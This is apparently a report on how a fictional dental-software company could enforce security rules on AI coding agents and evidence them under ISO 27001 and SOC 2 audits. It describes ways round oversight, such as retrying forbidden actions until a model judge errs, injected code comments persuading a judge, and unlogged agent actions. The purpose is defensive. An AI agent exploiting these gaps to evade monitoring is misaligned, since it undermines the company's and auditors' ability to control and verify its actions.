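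The review therefore needs two people with different knowledge. The owner of the written rule should approve what each term means and go through examples of allowed and refused requests. A security engineer should check that the code and the enforcement point implement that meaning. A second model can point out likely problems, but it may misread the rule in the same way as the first. The developer whose agent the rule restricts should not be the only reviewer.

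ContextCov generated about 66 checks per project. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each, reviewing one project would take over two hours, and every substantial change to its instructions file would require more review. Larkfield could limit generated checks to its six security rules and leave matters of style to the agent.

### When a second model judges the action

Some rules, such as "Ask before you change anything that affects how patients' data is stored", have no fixed condition to translate, but a second model can judge whether an action breaks them. Claude Code has one hook that asks a model for a single verdict and another that starts a second agent, which can use tools to investigate first. Both verdicts are model outputs, so they have the same kind of uncertainty as the original agent's own reading of the rule.

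Sharma's experiment gives some idea of the error rate. A model that judged the 384 flagged violations agreed with the human annotators on 85.4% of them, so it disagreed on about one in seven. Its task was easy because it was given the flagged code and the rule. When a model acted as a critic during the work, 50.3% of patches passed the checks, compared with 67.0% when there was no feedback. That comparison needs some caution because the paper reports the same count, 151 of 300, for the critic's patches under the generated checks and under the critic's own review, which may be a copying error.

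If a judge's answers vary from one time to the next, an agent may also get a forbidden action through by retrying. Suppose the judge wrongly allows a forbidden action 5% of the time, and each verdict is independent. An agent that tries ten versions of the action has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of getting one through. A fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same request. Larkfield could limit repeated attempts by ending the session after the second or third refusal. Cupcake has a similar "timeout" for agents that repeatedly break rules.

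The judge may also read text that an attacker wrote, such as a code comment claiming that the change is already approved. Such text cannot persuade a fixed policy, which Mondl and colleagues consider the main advantage of one. Larkfield can limit the danger by giving the judge only the proposed action and the rule, not the agent's explanation. It can also let the judge refuse an action or refer it to a person, but never permit something that a fixed rule forbids. A wrong verdict could then cause an unnecessary refusal or miss a breach that the fixed rules do not cover, but it could not override those rules.

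ContextCov lets its judge issue only warnings. This suits rules about software design, because a reviewer can still reject the change later, but not rule 4, on customers' personal data, because the vendor may already have the data by the time anyone reads the warning.

### What developers pay for it

Organisations have published little about running such checks on their own developers. The closest account comes from Sondera. Mondl and colleagues report from field testing that policy writers tend to make policies too strict when the stakes are high, and that developers then switch the protection off entirely. They give no figures for how often this happened or how much time developers lost. Sondera's business is in controls for agents, though this finding does not promote them. Cupcake's developers claim that agents perform better when rules move out of the model's input and into code, but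 its description includes no measurements either.

The best available timings are Sharma's. With generated checks, the average task took 422 seconds, about 29% longer than with the instructions file alone. The median rose by a similar proportion, from 185 to 240 seconds. A developer is more likely to notice the extra minute when waiting for the agent than when doing other work. The tasks came from a benchmark with no developers involved, so the times don't include the effort Sondera describes of finding out why a legitimate action failed and whom to ask about it.

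## What do ISO 27001 and SOC 2 require of a control?

The dental practices that buy Larkfield's software cannot inspect its database relay or branch rules, so some will want an outsider's judgement of the company's security before they hand over patients' data. ISO 27001 and SOC 2 are two common ways to provide one. For ISO 27001, a certification body checks how a company manages its security risks, then issues a certificate. For SOC 2, an accounting firm examines the company's controls and writes a report with its opinion. Both frameworks are older than most coding agents, so Larkfield has to work out how its six rules fit into them.

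### ISO 27001 starts from risks

ISO 27001 is an international standard that ISO and IEC publish jointly. Its third edition (ISO, 2022) sets requirements for an information security management system, which is how a company identifies its security risks, deals with them and checks the results. Ireland's national standards shop lists the 2022 edition as current.

A company that claims to conform to ISO 27001 must meet all the requirements in clauses 4 to 10. It sets the boundaries of its security management system, taking into account its dependence on other organisations (clause 4). Management adopts a security policy and assigns responsibilities (5). The company assesses its risks and chooses controls (6), makes sure its people are competent and know the policy (7), and carries out its plans (8). It then measures and audits the results (9) and corrects failures (10). Clause 4 requires Larkfield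 to consider the vendors whose models its agents use, and clause 8 requires it to control outside services that affect security.

Under Clause 6, Larkfield determines which controls it needs. It first sets criteria for the risks it will accept and chooses a method that gives consistent results when repeated. It then names an owner for each risk, estimates the consequences and a realistic likelihood, and compares the result with its criteria. Rule 2, for example, addresses the risk that an agent deletes the appointments table with a developer's login. The practices would then lose their bookings until Larkfield restored a backup. Larkfield has to judge the likelihood, but it could hardly call it negligible, because agents run many commands and do not follow written rules reliably.

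The company then treats the risk in six steps:

1. Choose how to treat it, for example by reducing it.
2. Determine the necessary controls. The company can design them itself or take them from any source.
3. Compare them with the list in Annex A of the standard, to check that nothing necessary is missing.
4. Write a Statement of Applicability.
5. Draw up a plan for treating the risk.
6. Have the risk owner approve the plan and accept the risk that remains.

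Annex A contains 93 controls, down from 114 in the 2013 edition, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*. A company has to consider all of them but does not have to adopt them all. ISO 27001 also does not require controls that never fail, because the owner can accept a remaining risk. An owner at Larkfield could accept a rule that agents sometimes break, as long as the remaining risk meets the company's criteria, but should know how many times a year to expect agents to break it.

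### The Statement of Applicability

The Statement of Applicability lists the controls that the company considers necessary, the reasons for including them, whether it has implemented each one, and the reasons for leaving out any Annex A control. Four rows of Larkfield's statement might look like this:

| Annex A control | Necessary? | Reason | Implemented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 Privileged access rights | Yes | An agent with administrator rights could delete production data | Yes |
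| 8.32 Change management | Yes | A faulty change could expose patients' data | Yes |
| 8.12 Data leakage prevention | Yes | A prompt can carry patients' data to a model's vendor | No, planned for March |
| 8.30 Outsourced development | No | Larkfield's own developers write its software | – |

The third row shows that a company can call a control necessary and still report that it is missing, so Larkfield does not need to present a line in AGENTS.md as data leakage prevention to fill the row. The reason in the last row is open to challenge because a vendor's model now writes part of the code. Larkfield could reply that its developers direct the agent and review its work. Either way, clause 8.2 requires a new risk assessment when a company makes a significant change, and introducing coding agents probably counts as one.

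Some companies publish their statements. The software company Visma Verzuim's *Statement of Applicability ISO 27001:2022* (2023) opens with a description of the scope and a declaration by management, and has columns for the control, whether it applies, the justification and the status. Such a statement gives customers information that the certificate lacks. According to the consultancy High Table's guide *How to write an ISO 27001 Statement of Applicability*, a company can get certified with very few Annex A controls, and the statement is the document that people request most often after the certificate. A dental practice that wants to know whether Larkfield limits its agents' access should therefore ask for the statement as well as the certificate.

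Clause 9.2 of ISO 27001 requires internal audits at planned intervals. They check whether the management system meets the standard and the company's own requirements, and whether the company has put it into effect. High Table describes the internal audit as a rehearsal for the certification audit, in which an outside body decides whether to grant the certificate. The auditor has to be impartial, so the engineer who wrote the Rego code for rule 2 should not audit it.

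ISO 27001 does not mention committing secrets, but if Larkfield adopts "Never commit secrets" as one of its own requirements for its management system, its internal auditor can hold the company to it. Each committed password is then a nonconformity, the standard's term for a failure to meet a requirement. Under clause 10.2, Larkfield would have to correct it, find the cause, check for similar cases and keep records. A rule for agents that the company cannot enforce may therefore produce repeated nonconformities.

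### Controls on conduct and controls on systems

ISO sorts the Annex A controls into organisational, people, physical and technological ones. For coding agents, a more useful distinction is between controls a company can meet mainly with documents and staff conduct and those that usually require limits on its systems.

Controls 5.1, 5.10 and 5.36 mainly concern documents and conduct. Control 5.1 requires security policies that management has approved and relevant staff have acknowledged. Control 5.10 requires documented rules for the acceptable use of information and equipment, and control 5.36 requires regular reviews of whether people and systems comply with the company's policies and standards. Larkfield's six rules could form part of the documents for 5.1 and 5.10. But a text file alone does not meet 5.10 or 5.36, because the company also has to implement the rules under 5.10 and review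 compliance under 5.36.

ISO 27002 gives more detailed guidance on these controls, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 27002:2022* (2022) contains the same text. Under control 5.1, people who receive a policy should acknowledge that they understand it and agree to comply. The guidance defines personnel as people who work under the organisation's direction, such as employees, contractors and volunteers. This covers Larkfield's developers but not its agents. An agent can output "I will follow these rules", but this does not oblige it to follow them.

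The controls in the next table bear more directly on what an agent can reach or change.

| Annex A control | What it requires | What Larkfield could do for coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 Segregation of duties | Separate conflicting duties | Require a colleague's approval before a merge |
| 8.2 Privileged access rights | Restrict and manage powerful access rights | Give no agent account administrator rights |
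| 8.3 Information access restriction | Restrict access according to the company's access policy | Deny agents the tables of customer data |
| 8.4 Access to source code | Manage who can read and change code and development tools | Let agents push only to separate branches |
| 8.9 Configuration management | Set, document, monitor and review configurations | Compare the managed settings on each laptop with the approved version |
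| 8.15 Logging | Produce, protect and analyse logs | Send agents' logs to a server they cannot change |
| 8.25 Secure development life cycle | Set and apply rules for secure development | Run security checks before each merge |
| 8.28 Secure coding | Apply secure coding principles | Scan agents' code for known faults and have a person review it |
| 8.31 Separation of environments | Separate and secure development, testing and production | Give agents credentials for development only |
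| 8.32 Change management | Put changes through a set procedure | Release only changes that passed review |

Even here, ISO names no particular mechanism. A company could meet 8.25 and 8.28 largely through trained developers who follow written rules and review each other's code. It would find 8.2 much harder to meet that way, because telling an agent not to use its administrator rights does not restrict those rights.

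Control 5.3, on separation of duties, falls between these cases. The guidance gives examples of duties to separate, such as starting, approving and carrying out a change, or writing and reviewing code. For small organisations, which may struggle with this, it suggests monitoring, audit trails and supervision as alternatives. A company with two developers could therefore let one of them release a change alone, provided somebody examines the record afterwards.

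The guidance on access control (5.15) fits an agent best. It applies access rules to "entities", which can be people or technical items such as machines, devices or services. It also favours rules that forbid everything the company has not expressly permitted. An agent with its own account is easy to treat as such an entity. In ISO's terms, it is therefore more like a service whose access the company restricts than an employee whom the company instructs.

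A passage in control 5.2 also applies to the developer. It lets people with security responsibilities assign tasks to others, but they remain accountable and should check that the others did the work correctly. ISO probably had human colleagues in mind, but the principle is consistent with Larkfield's definition of the author as the person who gave the agent the task.

### SOC 2 sets outcomes

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). SOC 2 auditors use the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), whose title names the five categories a report can cover. Only security is compulsory, according to *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (Colby, 2023), an article on an audit firm's website. Since Larkfield handles patients' data, its customers may also want the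 report to cover confidentiality or privacy.

A criterion describes an outcome. As Colby explains, the criteria do not define the controls a company must have, and the company has to identify its own. Four criteria matter most for rules about agents:

- **CC5.3** requires a company to set expectations in policies and to have procedures that put those policies into action.
- **CC6.1** requires software, infrastructure and system designs that restrict access to protected information.
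- **CC7.2** requires monitoring for anomalies that may indicate attacks, natural disasters or errors, and analysis of what the monitoring finds.
- **CC8.1** requires a company to authorise, test, approve and document changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures.

CC5.3 gives written rules their clearest role, but it also requires procedures. Larkfield's sentence about the approved registry states an expectation, and the ticket, the security engineer's check and the copying of the package into the registry put it into action. CC6.1 comes closest to requiring technical enforcement, since it names software and infrastructure. CC8.1 covers changes to data as well as code, so deleting appointments without approval falls under it even if no code changed.

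Many criteria end with the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, these objectives are mainly the commitments a company has made to its customers and the requirements its system has to meet. If Larkfield promises in its contracts that only authorised staff can read patients' records, the auditor has to consider whether its controls support that promise, including when an agent queries the database. Broader promises therefore require stronger controls, and a claim on its sales page that "AI never touches patient data" could create a commitment that Larkfield cannot meet.

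Under each criterion, the AICPA lists points of focus, which are characteristics that a suitable control may have. One point under CC6.1 is that people, infrastructure and software are identified before they gain access to information. One under CC7.2 is that detection should cover unauthorised actions by authorised personnel, which closely matches the case of an agent working under a developer's login. Colby counts almost 300 points of focus across 61 criteria.

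The AICPA does not require an assessment of each of these points of focus, and a company may adapt them or consider other characteristics. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) explains that the 2022 revision changed the points of focus but not the criteria. The revised points encourage companies to consider every type of access, including system and service accounts. An agent's own account would probably belong to one of these types. Larkfield would not fail CC6.1 merely for omitting a point, but its auditor may well ask why it omitted this one. The AICPA was still offering the 2022 version on 1 November 2026, the download date given in Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*.

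SOC 2 does not require automation either. A point of focus under CC5.1, which covers choosing controls, suggests a mix of manual and automated controls, and of preventive and detective ones. A company that cannot practically separate duties can use alternative controls, much as in ISO 27002.

### Design, operation and the two types of report

An auditor can ask whether a control would meet its aim if it worked as described (design effectiveness) and whether it actually worked that way over a period (operating effectiveness).

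Larkfield's branch rule can fail in its design or in its operation. If it accepts an approval from the developer who gave the agent the task, its design is wrong, even if the code host enforces it every time. If Larkfield corrects the design but an administrator switches the rule off for three weeks in June to speed up a release, the control fails in operation for those weeks.

SOC 2 has two types of report that differ on exactly this point.

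| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion on the design of controls | Yes | Yes |
| Opinion on operating effectiveness | No | Yes, over a stated period |
| Detailed description of the auditor's tests and their results | No | Yes |

A type 1 report usually refers to a single date. A dental practice that receives one from Larkfield can learn that the branch rule was suitably designed on that date, but the June gap would not appear in the report. A type 2 report covering June should disclose the gap if the auditor's tests detect it.

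ISO 27001 has no equivalent of SOC 2's Type 1 and Type 2 reports, but it also requires a company to check how its plans work in practice. Clause 8.1 requires enough documentation to give confidence that processes ran as planned. Clause 9.1 requires the company to evaluate how effective its management system is, using methods that should give comparable and reproducible results. How an auditor would test this for agents depends on the records the company keeps.

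### Is a rule in an instructions file a control?

ISO 27002 defines a control broadly, as a measure that maintains or modifies risk. Its examples include policies and practices as well as devices, and a note adds that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect. A line in AGENTS.md therefore seems to qualify, even though agents sometimes ignore it. It is a measure, and McMillan's experiment with the marker comment showed that such a line can change what agents do.

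A company can also argue that it would be inconsistent to accept a written instruction to a developer as a control and reject the same instruction to her coding agent. Neither framework requires software to enforce every rule, and both accept procedures that people carry out. Companies count instructions to staff, such as not sharing passwords and checking a caller's identity, among their security measures, although people sometimes forget them. ISO 27002 warns that technology alone can provide only limited security.

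The main opposing argument is in the introduction to ISO 27002, which explains that a security policy "can only maintain risk", whereas compliance with the policy can modify it. A sentence in an instructions file is a policy in this sense. To claim that it reduces the risk of deleted appointments, Larkfield has to show that agents comply with it, which the sentence itself does not ensure.

The comparison with staff is also weaker than it looks, because an auditor who accepts a written rule for employees relies on more than the text. Annex A supports such rules with acknowledgement (5.1), training (6.3) and a disciplinary process (6.4), all of which are measures for people. A person who carries out a manual control, such as a monthly review of access rights, can record that she did it and what she found. An agent that reads a rule and complies usually leaves no record that the rule affected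 its behaviour. Logs of its tool calls may show that no breach occurred, but then the logging and log review are serving as the control.

How much of this matters depends on how Larkfield words its claim. The table gives three ways it could describe its control for rule 1.

| Wording of the control | Would it meet the aim if it worked as described? | Could Larkfield show that it worked? |
|---|---|---|
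| "Every project contains the instruction 'Never commit secrets.'" | Doubtful, because an agent can receive the instruction and still commit a password | Easily, by searching the projects for the file |
| "Agents do not commit secrets." | Yes, but this is the aim itself and not a measure that achieves it | Only by searching the commits for secrets, which needs another control |
| "The code host refuses any push in which the scanner finds a secret, and only a security engineer can override it." | Largely, although disguised passwords get through | Yes, from the scanner's settings and its record of refusals and overrides |

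With the first wording, Larkfield could prove that a weakly designed control operates almost perfectly. The second wording commits Larkfield to the right outcome but gives it no means of achieving it. An organisation that relies on its instructions file alone has to choose between these wordings, and I expect a careful auditor to object to both.

 

An instructions file is still good evidence that Larkfield has given its agents the company's rules, and it belongs under 5.1, 5.10 and CC5.3. It is almost no evidence that the agents cannot delete production data. Larkfield needs an access restriction to support that claim.

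The hard cases are rules that no mechanism can apply, such as "Ask before you change anything that affects how patients' data is stored". Larkfield could combine the written rule with a required review by a security engineer of any change to the database structure. The review is a manual control that leaves a record, and the written rule reduces the number of problems that reach the reviewer. If breaking a rule would do little harm, a risk owner might reasonably accept the written rule alone. Neither framework specifies when a written rule is enough, and two auditors could reach different conclusions.

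### The six rules under both frameworks

For every Larkfield rule, the written text falls under 5.1 and 5.10 in ISO 27001 and CC5.3 in SOC 2, and monitoring falls under 8.15 in ISO 27001 and CC7.2 in SOC 2. The table lists the criteria specific to each rule, the control Larkfield could put forward, and what the sentence in the instructions file contributes. Matching criteria to rules involves judgement, and an auditor may prefer other criteria.

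| Rule | ISO 27001 Annex A | SOC 2 | Main control | What the written rule adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Never commit secrets | 5.17 Authentication information, 8.4, 8.28 | CC6.1 | Secret scan at push | May prevent leaks that the scanner would miss |
| 2. Never delete production data without an approved request | 8.2, 8.3, 8.13 Information backup, 8.31 | CC6.1, CC6.3 (access rights), CC8.1 | Agents' accounts with no right to delete | Explains how to open a request |
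| 3. Install packages only from the approved registry | 5.21 Supply chain security, 8.7 Protection against malware | CC6.8 (unauthorised software) | Network limit and approved registry | Gives the registry's address |
| 4. Keep customers' personal data out of prompts and logs | 5.34 Privacy, 8.11 Data masking, 8.12, 8.33 Test information | CC6.1, CC6.7 (movement of information) | Invented patients in the development database | May keep a name out of a log that the agent designs |
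| 5. Someone other than the author approves every production change | 5.3, 8.32 | CC6.3, CC8.1 | Branch rule that maps agents to people, and approval for direct access | Little |
| 6. Use only approved models and MCP servers | 5.19 Supplier relationships, 5.23 Cloud services, 8.9 | CC6.8, CC9.2 (vendors) | Managed settings and a network limit or gateway | Little, because the settings apply before a task begins |

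The criteria that apply to Rule 4 depend on which categories the SOC 2 report covers. The security category covers unauthorised disclosure, but if Larkfield adds confidentiality or privacy, the auditor also applies the criteria specific to those categories. A customer who cares most about patients' data should check which categories the report covers before reading about individual controls.

Larkfield's wording of rule 5 could cause trouble in either audit because it covers "every" production change. If the booking system fails at night and only one engineer is on call, she has to break the rule or leave the practices without their appointments. Both frameworks allow for exceptions. A point of focus under CC8.1 suggests a process for emergency changes, and ISO 27002 recommends that the security policy include procedures for exceptions. Larkfield could let the engineer on call release an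 urgent fix alone if a colleague reviews it the next working day. It has to write that exception into the policy first, or its own auditor would have to record the fix as a breach.

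## What evidence shows an auditor that agents were kept within policy?

Rule 5 requires someone other than the author to approve every production change. It is the easiest of Larkfield's rules to audit because each change leaves records on its way to production. Suppose an accounting firm tests the rule for a SOC 2 type 2 report covering January to June. Larkfield's control has two parts: the code host blocks a merge until a colleague of the person responsible approves it, and direct access to production requires a second person's approval. The figures below are hypothetical.

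### Testing rule 5 over six months

The auditor needs a complete list of production changes, known as the population. Larkfield exports 400 merged changes from its code host. That list leaves out any changes that bypassed the code host, which are the most likely to have had no review. The auditor therefore compares it with the logs of the release system, the database relay and the cloud provider, and finds six more changes that engineers made directly in production, bringing the population to 406.

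From these the auditor picks 40 at random and asks Larkfield for the records of each. Unleash's *Streamlining Change Management for SOC 2 Compliance*, a software vendor's guide, lists four records that should link to one another: a ticket giving the reason for the change, the pull request, proof of review and testing, and a timestamped record of the deployment. With these, the auditor can check:

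- who gave the agent the task, and who approved the change
- whether the approval came after the last commit and before the release
- whether the approved version is the one that went live
- whether the automated tests passed

The table shows four results that the auditor might find.

| Change | Submitted from | Task given by | Approved by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix for the invoicing test | The agent's account | Mira | Jonas, a colleague | Meets the rule |
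| New text for appointment reminders | The agent's account | Mira | Mira | Exception, because only one person was involved |
| Calendar update | Mira's account | Mira | Jonas, before the last commit | Exception, because nobody approved the last commit |
| Urgent repair at night | The on-call engineer's account | Nobody, she wrote it herself | Jonas, the next working day | Meets the rule, if the policy already contains the emergency exception |

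### What one exception means

If the reminder text is the only exception among the 40, the exception rate in the sample is 2.5%. That suggests about ten such changes in the population, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to about forty.

A single exception doesn't usually decide the auditor's opinion. The auditor reports it with the other test results, then considers its cause to judge whether the control still worked well enough over the period. Mira could approve her own agent's change because the branch rule compared accounts, not people, so the same gap existed for every change from the agent's account. The auditor would have to treat this as a design fault and examine all of those changes. If an engineer had instead forgotten one manual approval, a larger sample without further exceptions might show that the lapse was isolated.

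A sample with no exceptions is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if 27 of the 406 changes had broken the rule, a random sample of 40 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. Breaches that fall close together are no easier to catch. If an administrator switched the branch rule off for three weeks in June and nine changes went live without a second person, the sample would miss all nine about 39% of the time.

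The auditor can find that gap in the history of the branch rule's settings, if the code host keeps one. A program could also compare the responsible person with the approver for all 406 changes, so people need to check only the mismatches. The comparison relies on Larkfield's list of who is responsible for each agent account, so an error about one account would affect the result for every change from it.

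### Testing a rule that exists only as text

Now suppose Larkfield has no branch rule and relies on a line in AGENTS.md telling agents not to release a change until a second person has approved it. The auditor can confirm from the project's history that the line was there all year. If Larkfield logs which instructions files the harness loads, the auditor can also confirm that the line reached the model.

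The auditor cannot get a list of the occasions when an agent should have waited, because an agent that overlooks the rule doesn't record that it did. The auditor can use the release log instead, but it records only outcomes. If every release had a second approver, that may be because Larkfield's developers always ask a colleague, whatever their agents do.

| What the auditor needs | Branch rule | Line in AGENTS.md |
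|---|---|---|
| A list of occasions when the rule applied | The release and production logs | None |
| A way to repeat the control | Try to merge an unapproved change in a test project | Give an agent a similar task, which may end differently the next time |
| Evidence that the control stayed the same | The history of the setting | The history of the file, although the model and the rest of its input may have changed |

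The second row affects the amount of work most. One refused merge and a history showing no changes to the setting are good evidence for the whole six months, whereas seeing an agent comply in one session is evidence about that session only.

The remaining source of evidence is the staff's own account. A developer may honestly but wrongly report that her agent always waits for approval, because she remembers the sessions in which it did. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026) warns that a rushed SOC 2 examination may rely too heavily on such inquiries where more thorough testing is needed.

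### What platforms and agents record

GitHub has the most detailed public description of an audit trail for agents. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists the fields in each entry, including the action, a marker that the actor was an AI agent, the person who initiated the event and, for events from an agent session, the session's identifier. An owner of the company's GitHub account can filter the log for Copilot's actions over the last 180 days.

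January to June lasts 181 days, and the auditor will probably arrive after the period has ended. By mid-July, the log view no longer shows the first two weeks of January, so Larkfield has to copy the log elsewhere during the period. The security company Cantina notes in *Who was the agent acting on behalf of* that GitHub recommends streaming the log to a system that collects security records. GitHub's list of current sessions covers only the last 24 hours, according to its *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise*.

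Cantina also points out that the audit log leaves out the prompts a developer sends to Copilot on her own machine. GitHub began to fill this gap in July 2026. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a feed of prompts, responses and tool calls from several code editors, including Visual Studio Code. A company can receive the records as a stream or fetch them through an API. The preview is open only to certain enterprise customers, and GitHub shortens the text of any record that would exceed 1 MB and marks it as truncated. An agent's longest prompts, such as those containing a large database result, are the most likely to lose text.

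Such a feed, like a gateway's log of complete prompts, can itself break rule 4, on customers' personal data. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security standards for card payments, addressed the same problem in its October 2026 guidance on AI systems. According to Help Net Security's *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (2026), the guidance recommends logs that support an investigation without retaining sensitive payment data. Larkfield could remove names and treatments before storing the records, but the records would then be incomplete if a later dispute depended on those details.

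For Claude Code, the nearest equivalent is the file on the developer's laptop where it saves every message and tool result. The developer can edit or delete that file, so it is poor evidence about her own conduct. Larkfield could instead use a hook to send each tool call to a company server. By default, a tool call continues when its hook fails, so an empty hour in the server's log could mean that the agent did nothing or that the server was down.

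Some actions leave only partial traces, whichever of these records the company keeps.

| Action | What the records contain | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| An agent runs a script that it wrote | The command and its output | The files and network addresses the script used |
| An agent calls a tool on an MCP server | The call and the reply | What the server did with the data |
| A developer pastes in code from an unapproved assistant | A commit in her name | Any sign that a model wrote the code |
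| A colleague approves a change | His account and the time | Whether he read it |
| An agent never attempts a forbidden command | No such command | Whether the written rule was the reason |

Operating-system logs or a monitor around the whole agent could fill the gap in the first row, but no log can fill the gap in the last row.

### Attributing an action to a person or an agent

Attribution is simple if the agent has its own identity. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that Copilot's cloud agent appears as the author of its commits, with the person who gave it the task as co-author. Since March 2026, each commit also links to the session's logs, so an auditor can trace a line of code to the request that led to it. GitHub's *Manage and track agents* notes that GitHub signs these commits. The signature shows where a commit came from, but not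 whether anyone reviewed it.

The difficult case is an agent that worked under a developer's login. Suppose the cloud provider's log contains a change to the live booking system, made at 15:02 on 14 May with Mira's credentials. An auditor, or Larkfield's own security engineer, could trace it as follows:

1. Take the exact command, the time and the computer's address from the cloud provider's log.
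2. Search the records of Mira's agent sessions for a tool call with the same command within a few seconds of 15:02.
3. If there is one, read the earlier part of the session to find out whether Mira asked for the change or the agent chose it while doing something else.
4. Look for an approved ticket that covers it.

A match in the second step is good evidence that the agent sent the command, but the absence of a match proves little. Mira may have typed the command herself, the agent may have run it from inside a script, or the session file may be incomplete. A developer who made a mistake by hand could blame her agent, and the records might not show which of them ran the command.

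Whether Mira or the agent chose the command makes no difference to the test of rule 5. Larkfield holds the person who gave the agent the task responsible for what it did, so Mira needed a colleague's approval either way. It does affect the correction. If the agent chose the command, Larkfield should narrow the agent's access, while a mistake by Mira would call for a change to her access or training. If the agent had a separate account, or a token that identified both of them, the first log entry would show which of them chose the command.

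### Who may approve a change that an agent wrote?

The audit test assumed that the author is the person who gave the agent the task. An auditor might define the author differently, because the AICPA's criteria were not written with agents in mind. *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, by the accounting firm Wolf & Company, summarises the 2022 points of focus as requiring that nobody can approve or test their own work. Whether an agent's code counts as the developer's own work is debatable.

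Letting her approve the change has some merit. She did not write the code, so she may read it more critically than her own, and she knows what the change should do. However, separation of duties is also meant to stop a person from deliberately putting a harmful change into production alone, which a developer can do if she both directs an agent and approves its output. She will also probably miss any misunderstanding in her own request when she reviews the result. An auditor who accepts her approval would need to see some other safeguard, such as a later review by a colleague, which both frameworks allow for very small teams.

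Some companies want to go further and have a second agent review the code. *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on the forum of the compliance software company Vanta, describes one team's plans to drop human approvers for certain tiers of changes. The team asks other users how they define "approval" in their controls, whether the reviewing model's pass or fail can count as the authorised control, and how to stop Vanta's automated test from flagging every such merge. It also asks whether any user's auditor has accepted the arrangement.

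A reviewing agent checks every change with the same effort, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the change. Suppose 2% of an agent's changes contain a serious fault. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first agent's and it misses a fifth of the faults, 0.4% of changes reach production with a serious fault. If both agents run on the same model and misread requirements in the same way, the reviewer might miss four-fifths, and the figure rises to 1.6%. A person who controls both agents' instructions could also defeat the check on purpose and get a change into production without anyone else's approval.

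Auditors have published few views on this, and most come from people with something to sell. A webinar advertisement from the security company UnderDefense and the accounting firm Boulay warns that SOC 2 auditors often expect to see humans reviewing code and approving changes. Scalr, whose product controls changes to cloud infrastructure, argues in *Can AI agents change infrastructure and stay compliant* that an agent's change is no problem in itself if it passes the same gate as any other change. These two positions are compatible because Scalr keeps the gate in place, whereas the Vanta team proposes to take the human out of it.

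Help Net Security reports that PCI Council guidance describes two approaches, one in which a person approves each task and another in which AI systems carry out authorised actions under monitoring. For the second, the organisation should define which actions are permitted, which need approval, what triggers a shutdown and how to reverse a change, and a named person should remain ultimately responsible. The guidance is advisory and concerns payment systems, but it suggests which controls might make it defensible to let agents make some changes without human approval.

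Larkfield could apply this to text corrections on its public website, where mistakes are easy to reverse and no patient data is involved. The security team would control the reviewing agent, and a person would check some of the changes each week. Larkfield would first have to write this exception into rule 5, as with urgent fixes.

Faster development may also remove evidence that the auditor needs. In an account of how it secures its own software development, Anthropic recommends giving security agents access to chat threads, earlier reviews and the code, and not requiring detailed documentation at stages that may no longer need it. That may work well for finding security faults, but an auditor who wants to know who authorised a change will still need a ticket, or an equivalent record that the company can retrieve months later.

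### What standards bodies have added for AI

As of early December 2026, the AICPA had no separate SOC 2 criteria for AI in force. In late October it opened a consultation on changes to its criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*), with comments open until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). According to Secureframe, which sells compliance software, the draft deals with AI by adding points of focus to existing criteria, and it has three criteria for change management instead of the current one. Having three would probably mean more specific tests of rules like rule 5. The AICPA has published no comparison of the old and new criteria, so Secureframe advises readers to treat any mapping between them, including its own, as an interpretation.

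The AICPA has meanwhile backed a separate scheme for agents, the AIUC-1 framework, which the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. Bramwell (2026) reported the partnership between the AICPA and AIUC on 19 October in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. On 2 December the AICPA and its partner body, CIMA, appointed Amy Pawlicki to lead their work on AI (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA and CIMA Advance Trust in AI with Appointment of Amy Pawlicki*).

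AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, has more than 50 controls, covering risks such as unauthorised actions by an agent. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026), one of its accredited assessors, says that an auditor examines code, configuration and logs while AIUC runs thousands of hostile prompts against the agent. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* adds that AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. It also warns of conflicts of interest, because AIUC writes the framework, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would cost their own insurance business money.

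The scheme is aimed at companies that sell agents. If the vendor of Larkfield's coding agent held the certificate, Larkfield could use it when assessing the vendor under rule 6. The certificate would not be evidence that Larkfield had switched on the sandbox or that Jonas had approved Mira's changes.

Other frameworks fill in parts of the picture.

| Framework | What it offers | What Larkfield could use it for |
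|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certifiable standard for how an organisation manages AI | Showing that somebody is responsible for its use of agents |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Guidance from the US standards agency, without a certificate | Identifying risks for the ISO 27001 assessment |
| COSO's guidance on generative AI | Ways to apply a widely used internal control framework, with templates for testing controls | Writing its own test procedures |
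| PCI Council's considerations for AI systems | Advice on permissions, approval and logs in payment environments | Deciding which actions need a person |

*What to Make of AIUC-1* makes the same distinction between ISO 42001, which examines the management system, and schemes that test how an agent behaves. COSO (2026), a group of accounting and auditing bodies, wrote its February 2026 guidance for external auditors as well as managers. The risks it lists include frequent configuration changes and drift in a model's behaviour. Both affect an audit that covers six months, because the agent in June may differ from the one in January.

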